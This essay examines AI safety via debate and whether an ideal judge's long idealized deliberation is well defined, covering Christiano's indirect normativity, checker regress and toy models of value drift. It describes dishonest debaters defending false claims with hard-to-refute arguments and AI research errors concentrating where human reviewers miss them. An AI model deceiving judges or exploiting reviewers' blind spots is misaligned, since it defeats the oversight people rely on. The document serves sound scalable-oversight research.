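# Drift and path dependence in idealized long human deliberation, and whether AI debate inherits them

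## Debate and the judge with unlimited time

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions honestly when their trainers cannot check the answers directly. Two AI systems argue before a human judge, who picks a winner, and training rewards the winning system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for their supervisors to judge unaided.

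Any such method needs an account of what a correct answer is. This is easy for arithmetic, but many of the questions people most want to ask a powerful AI system are partly about what is good or worth doing, and those have no answer key. One proposal from research on debate is that the right answer is the one the judge would give if she knew everything relevant and could think for as long as she liked. Nobody has ever done that much thinking, so the proposal rests on assumptions about how such thinking would go.

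### The rules of the game

The simplest version has two debaters, Alice and Bob, and five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

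The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues suggest giving the win to whoever "said the most useful true thing". The debaters choose their own sides, so neither has to defend a falsehood. They learn by self-play, improving by playing against themselves as the strongest Go programs do. After training, people can use the answers from step 2 without running the debate. To save human time, a model trained to predict the human's verdicts can judge most debates. The "actual judge" of a debate is therefore a human, or a trained model of one, who reads a transcript and picks the winner.

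Suppose the question is where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, so now Alaska looks right. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins.

The debate continued even though the judge felt sure at least twice. It ends when one debater no longer believes that any further statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Alice also cannot save herself by changing her answer. If she had responded to Bali with "Wait, Hawaii!" she would have lost immediately, since Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska. This keeps the debate on a single line of argument within an enormous tree of possible points about beaches, summer temperatures and jet lag. If both debaters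 are strong, each steers toward the line that suits it best, so the line they follow is evidence about how the others would have gone. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play one game of Go. She cannot assess the moves, but she can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

### Why lying should lose

The method rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The idea is that a liar has to defend a whole false story, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw in it. They give some evidence for the claim but treat whether it holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

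If it does hold, they hope for an honest equilibrium, meaning that in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that self-play can find such an equilibrium, at least approximately, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as ones trained with no safety measures. They take encouragement from an analogy with complexity theory, in which optimal debate can in principle let a judge with limited computing power settle far harder problems than she could check alone.

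Theorists have since found a problem with this argument, called obfuscated arguments, and partly solved it. A dishonest debater can sometimes produce, with little effort, a false argument that an equally capable opponent cannot refute with any reasonable effort. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, avoid the problem for claims that do not depend on any single piece of evidence. In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, no more than half support it, so she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Her opponent, Bob, can check one of the papers she cites at random, and he will find a misreported one at least a quarter of the time. A few repetitions will probably expose her. If she had claimed only 50 papers out of 99, one misreported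 paper could have overturned the result and Bob would have had to check all 50, so the protocol lets him win by showing that her case is that fragile.

For problems that break down into robust enough pieces, honesty is then the best strategy whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgment as a black box, with access only to the answers and not to how people reached them.

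Evidence from real judges is more modest. In Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people who read AI debates on unfamiliar technical topics improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, but were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

Both results assume there is a truth to lie about. Carro and colleagues wrote an answer key in advance, and Li and colleagues derive the truth of a large claim from human answers to smaller questions. A contested question of value has no answer key, and it is much less obvious what the smaller answers would be or why anyone should trust them.

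### The ideal judge

Debate needs a standard of correctness separate from the actual judge's verdict. Using the verdict itself would be simplest, but then whoever won would be right by definition, so the judge could never make a mistake and debate could never fail.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, list the reasons to expect such mistakes. People are biased, in that they answer quickly by rule of thumb and favour their own group. They lack expertise. Whether an injury amounts to malpractice depends on both medicine and law, and some questions call for more fields than any one person could master. They also have limited capacity, so nobody can look at a city and say what its best transit system would be. Irving and Askell add a less familiar reason, that correctness may be local. In a trust game, where one player hands over money in the hope that the other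 will return a share, the proper share can differ between communities, and an outsider's sincere opinion won't settle what it is.

An adversarial setting makes these weaknesses more harmful. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in an experiment with 369 people that devices such as needless jargon and padding moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), when AI systems do safety research, optimisation pressure will concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If the reviewers' verdicts were the standard, those mistakes would count as correct.

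Irving and Askell define the right answer by imagining the person without her limitations. Her biases have been pointed out in a way that helps her avoid them, and she has all the knowledge in the world and arbitrarily long to think. The right answer is "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed". This imagined person is the ideal judge. She is the same individual as the actual judge and starts from the actual judge's values, which is supposed to make her final answer an answer about what *this* person wants. In the vacation case, she would know all about the passport office and the climate of Alaska in January, and would hardly need the debaters. She would also have had time to reconsider whether she cares about warm beaches as much as she thought she did, which facts about Bali don't settle.

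Irving and Askell identify the ideal judge's final answer with what philosophers, following John Rawls, call reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as the mutual adjustment of judgments and principles. Someone starts with judgments about cases, looks for principles that would explain them, and gives up whichever she can better do without when the two clash. She reaches equilibrium when they fit together and no longer need revising. In the narrow version, she only makes her initial opinions coherent. In the wide version, she considers every principle she might plausibly adopt, along with all the relevant arguments, and everything is open to revision. Rawls doubted that anyone could get that far, and the encyclopedia calls the pure form "an impossibly demanding method", but the ideal judge is someone who has carried it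 out.

Reflective equilibrium is a state in which nothing is left to revise, whereas thinking for an arbitrarily long time is a procedure, so equating the two assumes that the procedure reaches the state. Rawls also allowed that a single person might have several possible equilibria, and that the "course of reflection itself" might affect which one she reached. A definition that refers to *the* answer a person would give therefore needs the further assumption that there is only one.

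Irving and Askell say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for humans, and they warn that it may break down when applied to real human judgment. They cite the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human being is a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. If Sugden is right, removing a person's errors does not reveal a complete set of answers, and the result depends on what someone has chosen to count as an error. Irving and Askell also expect disagreements between individuals and between cultures to survive reflection, so different people's ideal judges may well reach different verdicts.

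They are somewhat reassured that debate does not require anyone to have consistent values. A back-and-forth conversation meant to convince a person makes sense even if she relies on intuition and emotion. This seems right for running a debate, but it helps less in deciding whether the debate worked, because that requires comparing the winning answer with the right one.

More formal treatments explicitly distinguish the actual human from the ideal standard. In the UK AI Security Institute's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, H is the actual human, whose answers are noisy and sometimes systematically wrong. The standard is M(H), the output of a much larger computation M that consults H many times and is too large to run in full. Debate is a way to learn what M(H) would be without running it. This ideal combines a great many short consultations, whereas Irving and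 Askell imagine one person thinking for a very long time, and the two may give different answers.

### Writing the deliberation down

A deliberation process consists of a starting person, an environment, a sequence of inputs, a rule for changing one's mind and a stopping rule. Let s(t) be the person's state of mind at step t, including her beliefs, her values and her standards for what counts as a good argument. Let i(t) be the input she meets at that step, which could be a fact, an argument or a remark from someone else. The rule for changing her mind is a function F:

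s(t+1) = F(s(t), i(t))

The process begins at s(0), the person as she is today, and the environment supplies the inputs. Its endpoint e is its state when the stopping rule halts it, or the limit of s(t) if it never halts. The ideal judge's answer to a question is whatever a person in state e would say. Beisbart, Betz and Brun's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* gives an earlier formal model of a similar kind, made up of an agent's commitments and a theory meant to systematize them. Here s includes both.

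The actual judge of a debate also starts at s(0), but she gives her verdict after only a handful of inputs, all chosen by the debaters, whereas the ideal judge takes in everything relevant. Because the ideal judge's standards are part of s, she weighs the thousandth input by standards that the earlier inputs may have changed.

For e to serve as the definition of a right answer, three things have to be true of the process.

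Each step from s(t) to s(t+1) has to stay sane, meaning that the person could accept the change as learning something and can still tell good reasons from bad ones afterward. This condition can fail through corruption or drift. Corruption is a change of values by a route she would have rejected on reflection beforehand. It is called hijacking when an argument, idea or agent causes the change for reasons other than its merit. Drift is a gradual shift in values or standards over many steps that are each too small to notice.

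The process also has to settle, meaning that s(t) eventually stops changing or approaches a limit, at least in the respects that matter to the question. Otherwise the person keeps revising forever, wandering or going in circles, and there is no final answer.

Finally, order must not matter: the same person who meets the same inputs in a different sequence should reach the same e. The failure is path dependence, in which order or timing alone sends one person to different endpoints. For a finite list of inputs it is enough that swapping two neighbours never makes a difference, so that for every state s and every pair of inputs i and j

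F(F(s, i), j) = F(F(s, j), i)

That condition is too weak to rule out order effects in an endless deliberation, even one that settles. Let s be a running total and F add each new number to it. Swapping two neighbouring numbers never changes the total. Yet the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … adds up to about 0.693, while the same numbers add up to half of that if two negative terms follow each positive one.

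The three assumptions are separate, and a process can meet some of them while failing others. Someone who adopts the first persuasive theory she hears and never reconsiders settles at once, but where she settles depends entirely on what she heard first. Someone else might be bound to fall for one bad argument whenever she meets it, and never be talked out of it afterwards. Her deliberation converges in both senses, because it stops changing and reaches the same endpoint by every route, but that endpoint is corrupt.

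## What a long idealized deliberation consists of

We can't say where a deliberation process ends without specifying the process, and "all relevant knowledge and as long as she likes" leaves most of it unspecified. A full specification has to cover who starts, where she thinks, what she reads, whom she talks to, how far she may alter her own mind, when she stops, and which of her final thoughts count as the answer. Most proposals leave out several of these. Six years before he helped introduce debate, Christiano (2012) tried in *A formalization of indirect normativity* to specify a deliberation precisely enough for an AI system to use its result as a goal.

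### One mind and an unlimited computer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for giving an AI system a way to work out what is valuable, instead of a list of valuable things. Christiano's version goes roughly as follows.

1. Record one person's brain in great detail, and let H be a mathematical model that accounts for the recordings. Given what the person sees, H yields what she does next.
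2. Let T be an idealized computer that never runs out of memory or time.
3. Connect the two. Whatever the simulated person types goes to T, and whatever T displays is her next input.
4. She works out what should be done, using T for anything that helps.
5. When she has finished, she returns a single number, U.
6. The AI's goal is to make U as large as possible.

Christiano explains that T could be as simple as the mathematical definition of a Turing machine or a version of Python with unlimited memory, in the discussion under *formalizing value extrapolation*, the post that presented the idea to the forum LessWrong. In the formula s(t+1) = F(s(t), i(t)), H fixes the starting state s(0) and the rule F, and T supplies the inputs. But T only responds to what the person types, so she largely chooses her own inputs, unlike the actual judge of a debate.

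Nobody has to run this computation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2<sup>100</sup>, which is easy to define and very hard to compute exactly. We can still know that primes make up no more than half of that range, because every prime after 2 is odd. Christiano hopes that an AI could reason about U in the same way. It could infer that torturing people would probably make U low, because it could predict how a sensible person with a very long time to think would judge torture.

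Although U is mathematically fixed, the AI's behavior can still raise or lower it, because the deliberators have unlimited computing power and can simulate the AI. They can watch how it reasons and return a high number if it behaves well and a low one if it doesn't. An AI that understands this can get a high U only by behaving as they would want. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes the output as a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, but in Christiano's own account the deliberators only have to grade the AI, without writing human values down in any particular format. They could even grade in a way that pushes the AI to replace itself with a different kind of agent.

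### What Christiano expected to go wrong

Christiano claimed only that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal to meet the "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI pursuing it without any restrictions would not obviously bring about something terrible. He made the goal precise so that objections to it could be precise too. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, and in *formalizing value extrapolation* he says that nobody would want to run an AI with these values.

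Christiano himself worries that the simulated person might ask T to run a program that never finishes. T would then never reply, she would never receive another input, and the process would never output a number. He grants that T could stop any program that had run for, say, a million years. But he wants her to be able to run computations of any length eventually, so a fixed limit wouldn't work, and he thinks a complete safeguard runs into problems of self-reference. A commenter suggested giving T an oracle that can tell whether a program will ever halt, which would help but would also make U harder for the AI to reason about.

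Christiano was also unsure whether the AI would draw the right conclusions about U from a formal definition, which requires the process to work, and to work for the reasons its designers believe it does. Another commenter offered a thought experiment in which the brain recordings are replaced with a cryptographic hash, a short scrambled code from which nobody can recover the original in practice, and the definition gains a brute-force search that recovers it. U is the same number as before. People could still say that torture would lower it, but an AI that had only the formula could not work this out. Christiano's original write-up had suggested that an AI unable to reason this out could borrow people's understanding of one another, or ask them. The commenter doubted that the AI could frame the question if nobody knew how to formalize "torture". So nobody may be able to estimate even a well-defined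 endpoint, which matters for debate because it has to estimate endpoints without reaching them.

Christiano accepted that the person's values might change during the deliberation, for example when she realizes that her situation is hypothetical. One reader imagined being kidnapped and shut in a box for life to answer a single moral question, and predicted resentment, mental illness after about ten years, and a wrong answer given out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would not be alone in a box for long. With unlimited computing power, one of the first things she would do is make herself an extremely pleasant place to work. She would also create a community to work with, of copies of herself, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth.

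This answers the complaint about boredom, but it gives her a lot to do before she has any help. As other commenters pointed out, she would have to recreate people who don't yet exist in her world, organize them into a society that gets something done, and keep her own values steady. She might also put the task off forever, since she could have any pleasure she liked. And a decent person might refuse to search for companions by simulating whole worlds, because some of those worlds would be hellish for the people in them. These objections seem strongest at the beginning of the process, when she has the most power over her surroundings and nobody to stop her from misusing it. Most of the objections weaken if she gets through that period and has a sane community around her.

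One objection applies even if the community is well run. Its simulated members might conclude after long thought that each person should put her own interests first. They would then grade the AI on how well it served them, and the biological humans who built it would get nothing.

### Surroundings and company

A more protective design would start with several people instead of one. Each would be a whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a brain in software, and they would live together in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment. They would not have to judge situations too unlike those they had met before, and no powerful outside agent could manipulate them. An AI could take the reflective equilibrium of this group as its final goal. Since working that out is far beyond any realistic computer, the AI would at first learn from actual people instead. If those people later became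 corrupted, the AI might by then be capable enough to stop relying on them and work out the group's conclusions directly.

Familiar surroundings have a drawback, though, because many of the questions that call for an ideal judge are unfamiliar. Suppose a video game on a powerful computer accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be sentient. May the owner switch it off? Does it help if he saves the game first, and does it still help if he never means to resume it? What if identical creatures are alive in a thousand other copies of the game? Our gut feelings formed in a narrow range of situations, so there is little reason to trust them here. Always leaving the game on could also be wrong, because the computer might be able to do something much more valuable.

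Gut feeling deserves some weight because reflection can go wrong too. Someone who reasons her way to a theory of society that requires killing a whole class of people should trust her revulsion over her reasoning. Instinct and reflection probably work best as checks on each other, but then the rule for changing one's mind has to specify which gives way when they conflict. A "familiar and supportive" environment does not settle that. One could let people leave that environment for stranger experiences when they felt ready, so that they would not have to judge everything by thought alone, but they would then decide for themselves what counts as ready.

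Even the simulated body raises questions of this kind. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but that the capacity to be hungry may be part of what lets people care about the suffering of others. Some people think best while walking or lying face down on a couch, so the model may need to simulate those activities too. The essay concludes that every such decision is a hidden ethical judgment, and that hundreds of simulated years could magnify its effects.

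How much damage this does depends on whether the effects of the modeller's choices last. Christiano's deliberator can build herself a body and go for walks, so she can undo many of those choices if she sees a reason to. But a person modelled without hunger might never see a reason to add it.

### How far she may change

The ideal judge of a debate has all the knowledge in the world, which no human brain could hold. She must therefore either stay human and look things up, or become something much larger.

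In a modest version, the person deliberating keeps her present brain but has unlimited time and patience. She can observe any place at any time, past or future, and replay history with one detail altered. She cannot copy herself, modify herself, or grasp anything that is beyond her now. In an ambitious version she can do all of that, and she may end up as a civilization of altered copies or a single mind the size of a galaxy. The modest version is easier to trust, partly because it is easier to imagine. Her successor in the ambitious version would see far more, but might recommend filling the universe with something for which people today have no concept, and insist that any other choice would be a terrible mistake. The original person could not tell whether her successor had discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

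Someone deciding whether to have an old dog put down would not ask what the dog would want if it knew every fact about the universe, because a creature that knew all that would hardly be the same dog. People, unlike dogs, have wishes about what they would like to learn and become, which gives an idealized version of a person some claim to speak for the original. Those wishes probably do not extend to becoming a galaxy-sized mind.

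### Stopping and reading out the answer

Christiano's approach is to run the process long enough that its conclusions have probably stopped changing. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that this replaces "what is right and wrong?", which people have discussed for thousands of years, with "how long do we run the simulation?", about which nobody has useful intuitions. The essay grants that the length might not matter if the simulated person's moral views eventually settle, but adds that whether they settle may depend on the other choices.

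A simpler rule is to fix the length of the deliberation in advance. Ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, and they may take only those steps of reasoning that another ten copies would endorse after thinking about each step for a thousand years of their own. This guarantees that the process ends, but the copies may still be changing their minds when it does. The table compares this rule with the other two designs.

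| | Christiano's definition | Protected community | Ten checked copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts | A model of one person | Emulations of several people | Ten copies of one person |
| Surroundings | An unlimited computer, with which she builds the rest | Familiar, safe, supportive | Left open |
| Company | Whoever she creates | Other people from the start | Copies of herself, and more copies as checkers |
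| Self-change | Through altered copies that she runs on the computer | Left open | Only by steps the checkers endorse |
| Stopping | When she returns a number | At reflective equilibrium | After a thousand years |
| Answer | One number, which the AI tries to raise | The group's settled values | What the copies then want |

The last row leaves open whether the final person judges worlds or actions. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano distinguishes maximizing the expected value of U(w), which scores whole worlds, from maximizing that of U′(a), which scores actions. He leaves it unclear whether scoring actions is a satisfactory substitute. *Approval directed agents* uses scores for actions. An overseer called Hugh rates what an AI called Arthur does, and the rating that counts is the one Hugh would give with powerful computers, hindsight, many assistants and very long periods of time.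 Hugh doesn't need all of this at once, because his resources can grow as he needs them and Arthur can advise him on how to define a better overseer. Christiano later extended this approach by building the ideal out of many short delegations.

For debate, reading out the answer can be hard even though one just puts the original question to the ideal judge, because she may no longer think it was a good question. If the question was whether to go on vacation to Alaska or Bali, she might say that vacations rest on a confusion, and it isn't clear which debater would then win.

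### No answer key for the procedure

For many questions, one could make these choices by trying different procedures and keeping whichever gets the most answers right. Carro and colleagues could score their judges because they had an answer key. With a similar key, one could test whether people do better alone or in groups, and whether they do better hungry or fed.

Let P(q) be the final answer that a process P gives to a question q, and score P by how often P(q) is right. If the right answer to q is *defined* as P(q), then P scores 100%. Every other process also scores 100% when its own final answers are defined as right, even one that uses physical force to make the person agree. So accuracy cannot be the reason for choosing one process over another.

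Philosophers distinguish two reasons why an ideal judge's answer might be right. One is that there are moral facts independent of anybody's opinion and she is good at detecting them, as a good mathematician is good at detecting primes. In that case a process can be more or less accurate, even if nobody today can check its answers. The other is that a thing is valuable for a person *because* an idealized version of that person would value it, a view known as idealizing subjectivism. Irving and Askell's definition reads most naturally in this second way, which leaves no independent moral facts for the judge to detect.

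One could still borrow standards for ethics from subjects that do have answers, using the styles of reasoning that work in physics and statistics. This seems reasonable for catching plain mistakes, since a process that leaves someone believing that two plus two is five has clearly failed. It is less convincing for harder choices, such as whether to drop a strong moral intuition because it makes a theory untidy. Scientists favour simple theories, one may suppose, because the truth in their field is often simple. If there is no independent truth about value, that reason does not apply to ethics.

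### Where the right procedure could come from

If accuracy can't pick out the procedure, something else has to. One procedure may be special regardless of what anyone thinks of it. The best candidate is to give the person full information. Much of its appeal comes from cases like that of someone who wants a vacation and chooses Bali, not knowing that her passport won't arrive in time. Learning this corrects her plan without changing what she wants. A deeper argument is that once she knows everything, no later discovery could show that she had decided too soon.

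But most of what people want from an ideal judge is for her to sort out conflicts among their values. Someone might believe that it is wrong to let a child drown in front of her to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases do not differ in any way that matters. She has to give up one of these beliefs, but she could know every fact about the suit and both children without learning which. If she can't work out what to want for its own sake from what she knows now, it is hard to see why knowing more would help. Asking her to seek reflective equilibrium does not help much, because someone still has to decide how much weight to give intuitions against principles. Asking several versions of her to vote requires a voting rule. Removing her biases requires someone who can tell a bias from a value, and choosing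 calm reflection over angry reflection already relies on a judgment about which is better.

A person may not want full information. Some people would rather keep a comforting belief than find out that it is false, and would avoid finding out if they could. Forcing the facts on such a person's idealized self already overrules something she cares about.

Perhaps the person should choose the procedure herself, using the attitudes she actually has. If she trusts her calm self more than her angry self, for example, she would choose calm reflection. This respects the idea that the standard should be hers, but she may be as torn about procedures as about everything else. Telling her to decide by the best procedure wouldn't help, just as a club that can't agree on a voting rule can't settle the matter by voting under the best rule. Her choice could depend on something arbitrary, such as the weather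 or what she ate for breakfast.

It also gives some of her wishes an odd authority over the rest. Suppose she wants a colleague to fail, and also wants not to be the kind of person who wants that. Both are just desires, so it takes an argument to show that the second should win, even though most people would side with it. Her choice of procedure would also be beyond criticism, since it would be the standard for judging everything else. That doesn't fit how people think. If she learned that her favourite method of reflection would end in her giving up something she loves, she could reasonably count that against the method. And some people would happily choose a method that locked in their present opinions on the first day.

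The natural reply is that they wouldn't choose it if they were wiser. This leaves the choice to the person's idealized attitudes, which is circular, because we must already know which idealization makes her wiser. One might break the circle by accepting any procedure that the person approves of after going through it. This test usefully rules out processes that people regret afterwards, but it is far too easy to satisfy, because it allows any brainwashing thorough enough to make the person approve of it. For example, if a process made her care only about making paperclips, she would approve of it because it led to more paperclips.

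### Checkers all the way up

A compromise would start with a procedure she accepts now and use further deliberation to check each step, as the ten copies with their ten checkers do. But the checkers also reason in steps, over a thousand years, and nobody checks those steps. Adding more layers of checkers doesn't fix this, because nobody checks the last layer. The number of copies and the length of time raise the same problem. A hundred copies and a billion years sound better than ten copies and a thousand years, but any numbers she chose could be replaced by larger ones.

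People running a real process would stop when another check was no longer worth the effort. An imaginary process takes no effort, and if its output is supposed to constitute the right answer, any possible improvement suggests that the output was not quite right.

Adding checkers may also help less than it seems to. If ten independent reviewers each missed a bad step one time in ten, all ten would miss it only once in ten billion. But ten copies of one person are far from independent. If one copy misses the step because of a blind spot, all the other copies have the same blind spot, including those checking her work.

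One hope is that the details of the procedure eventually stop mattering. Perhaps beyond some point further copies, years and layers of checking never change the conclusion, and perhaps a wide range of starting procedures reach similar conclusions. They need not agree on everything. Presumably few of a person's idealized selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so we can say that brick-eating is a mistake for her without specifying exactly which selves count, just as we can call some people bald without an exact cutoff for the number of hairs. But the selves seem most likely to disagree on contested questions of value, which are the questions for which people most want an ideal judge.

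Even if every procedure she found reasonable led to the same result, she would not quite be bound to accept it. Suppose she learned that they would all make her cruel. She could conclude that cruelty is better than she had thought, or that the procedures were not so reasonable and she would have to rely on the values she has now.

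## How small changes add up over a long deliberation

A person who turned cruel in a single afternoon would probably notice, and if she didn't, her friends would. If she became slightly less kind every week for several centuries, there might never be a week in which anyone had a reason to object. The ideal judge is at greater risk of this than any living person because she takes so many more steps. Over a long deliberation, how far she drifts depends partly on the size of those steps, but much more on whether anything pulls her back.

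### Two toy models

We can reduce the person's whole state of mind s(t) to one number, x(t), which measures how far one of her values, such as the weight she gives to animal suffering, has moved since she started deliberating. She begins at x(0) = 0. A change of 1 is large enough that, at the start, she would say someone who had changed that much no longer shared her values.

In the first model, each step adds a small random amount e to wherever she already is:

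x(t+1) = x(t) + e

The steps are independent, average zero, and have a standard deviation, or typical size, of σ. The variances of independent steps add up, so after n steps the variance is nσ² and her typical distance from the start is σ√n. If σ = 0.01, one step is a hundredth of a serious change. Most of the steps cancel out, but after 10,000 steps her typical distance is 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is a serious change. At one step a day, that takes about 27 years. A copy of her who thought for a thousand years would take about 365,000 steps and typically end up about 6 from the start.

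The second model adds a restoring pull:

x(t+1) = ρx(t) + e

With ρ = 0.99, each step cancels one percent of her distance from where she started, so half of any displacement disappears within about 69 steps. The spread stops growing once the pull removes as much variance as the new steps add. If v is the variance at that point, then v = ρ²v + σ², so the typical distance is σ/√(1−ρ²), or about 0.07, whether she deliberates for one year or a million.

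This pull is so weak that someone watching her think could easily miss it. At a distance of 0.07, it moves her by 0.0007 per step, while the random part of the step is about fourteen times as large.

If the steps average 0.001 instead of zero, then without the pull they move her 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 on average. With the pull, she stops moving outward on average at 0.1, where the one percent she loses at each step equals the 0.001 she gains.

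| After 10,000 steps | Typical distance from random steps | Distance added by the lean |
|---|---|---|
| No pull | 1 | 10 |
| Pull, with ρ = 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.1 |

For the first 100 steps or so, her path looks much like an aimless one. Without a pull, after n steps the randomness takes her σ√n from the start and a lean of μ per step takes her nμ. The two distances are equal when n = (σ/μ)², which here is 100. By step 10,000, the lean has taken her ten times as far as the randomness.

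### What the models assume

Neither model describes a real person. The first assumes that her hundredth year of thinking about a question changes her mind as much as the first year did, which seems unlikely. If the typical size of step t were σ/t, the total spread would never exceed about 0.013, even with no pull. If the steps shrank only as σ/√t, the spread would grow without limit, but slowly, reaching about 0.03 after 10,000 steps.

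Other assumptions make the first model too optimistic. A person has many values, and if a hundred of them drifted independently, her overall distance from the start would be ten times as large as for one value. Her steps also may not be independent of each other, since someone who has just talked herself into a slightly harsher view may find the next harsh thought more natural. If the correlation between neighbouring steps is 0.9 and shrinks by the same factor with each additional step between them, the spread after a long time is more than four times what the formula gives.

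The second model has a more important assumption in it, which is that the pull always points to the place where she began. It could equally point somewhere else. Call the target m:

x(t+1) = m + ρ(x(t) − m) + e

After 1,000 steps, less than a hundredth of a percent of her original distance from m remains, so people with very different starting views would all end up close to m. This convergence happens whether m is a wise view or a monstrous one. m may also move, because what pulls her back is presumably her own standards or the people around her, and a long deliberation can change both. If m wanders with random steps a tenth as large as hers, it moves by about 0.1 over 10,000 steps and about 1 over a million steps, and she follows it.

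Even when the target stays fixed, x never completely stops moving. It settles only in the sense that it stays close enough to m for her answers to most questions to remain the same. If she is almost evenly split on a question, her answer could keep changing from day to day forever.

### Drift and learning

Sometimes a person's views should end up far from where they began. Someone who starts to care about pigs after finding out how farmers keep them has learned something, and a pull that returned her to her old opinion within a few months would be a defect. A pull that protects an ideal judge therefore has to correct her mistakes without undoing what she has learned.

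For a factual question, mathematics can distinguish learning from drift. Suppose someone estimates a fixed quantity from independent observations, each off by a typical amount σ. If she averages n of them, her error is about σ/√n, which shrinks as n grows. A view that drifts in independent random steps of typical size σ instead spreads out as σ√n. After 10,000 steps, the learner is off by about σ/100 and the drifter by about 100σ. If we could run a hundred copies of the person from the same start, each with her own random draw of inputs, the copies would end up close together if they were learning and far apart if they were drifting.

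This test would catch random drift but not a lean. With the lean of 0.001 and no pull, all hundred copies would finish around 10, give or take 1, and would look like a hundred people who had independently discovered the same thing. We could check whether 10 was the right answer to a factual question, but we would have nothing to check it against on a question of value where the right answer is defined as whatever the ideal judge concludes.

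A rough way to tell learning from corruption is to ask the person, at the start, whether the process that will change her views is a fair one. She might dislike a conclusion and still agree that reading history and talking to the people affected is a fair way to reach it. Asking what she thinks of her future views works less well. Plenty of people in 1800 would have been horrified by what their descendants believe about marriage or the vote, and their horror is not much of an argument against those beliefs. With drift, though, she may find nothing in the process to object to, because every step looks like an ordinary afternoon of thinking.

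### Whether reflection pulls people back

The reassuring row of the table applies only if real people have such a pull. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, doubts that human judgment can be trusted in very unfamiliar situations. In Rohin Shah's summary of two of Dai's posts for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, the argument is that human values do not extrapolate well, and the evidence is the range of answers people give to hypothetical cases like the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

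The argument relies on a comparison with machine learning. A program that has learned to recognise animals in daytime photographs may fail on night-time ones, a problem known as distributional shift. Human values also formed in a narrow range of circumstances. The mild version of the worry is that people, like software with bugs, behave badly in a few rare cases. The stronger version is that human values make sense only in a small region of possible situations, and that judgments outside it are bad or random. If so, a judge who spent a thousand years on unfamiliar questions would spend nearly all of that time outside the region.

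In the toy models' terms, the pull may have a limited range. A person who drifts while still near her starting point gets corrected when her friends are appalled, a plan of hers fails, or she meets someone she has hurt. She may get no such corrections when she thinks about how to treat minds that nobody has built yet. If the pull works only within 0.3 of her starting point and the random steps follow a bell curve, they would put her beyond 0.3 on about one step in 40,000, so she would probably stay within that range for all of a 10,000-step deliberation. Adding the lean raises this to about one step in 400, so she probably leaves the range, after which nothing corrects her and the lean keeps moving her further away.

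In one of the newsletter's examples, people create a paradise in which everyone constantly takes pleasant drugs with no side effects. They would be unlikely to check whether this was what they had wanted, since the drugs remove the motive for checking.

An obvious reply is that people can reason. Quick, intuitive value judgments may well be terrible in alien situations, but explicit reasoning has already worked very far from the conditions in which it evolved. Brains that evolved for foraging and gossip turned out to be capable of quantum mechanics. This seems to weaken the comparison with machine learning, because the famous failures of image classifiers occur very close to their training data, where a tiny change to a picture of a panda makes the classifier mislabel it. People can also notice that they are confused and slow down.

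This is a good reply to the claim that human reasoning fails as soon as it moves beyond familiar subjects. But physicists have experiments. If a physicist reasons her way to a false theory, measurements will sooner or later contradict it, so she doesn't have to rely on her own reasoning to correct the mistake. It is much less clear what would correct someone reasoning about value, so success in physics is weaker evidence about ethics than it seems. With enough time and friendly company, people might eventually reach good conclusions through explicit reasoning, but still be wrong for very long stretches. It might also be that only the few people who are especially good at explicit reasoning would reach them. That would be a problem for a definition that starts from one particular judge, who may not be one of those people.

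Another reply is that values may not be able to go wrong at all. If a person's values rank one very unfamiliar situation above another, it is unclear what could make that ranking mistaken. It can hardly be mistaken according to her own values, since it is part of them. Perhaps she would be indifferent between the two at first, and any later preference would come from learning more about them. Similarly, someone who can't choose between spending on schools and on hospitals is often unsure what the money would do, though her values may be clear.

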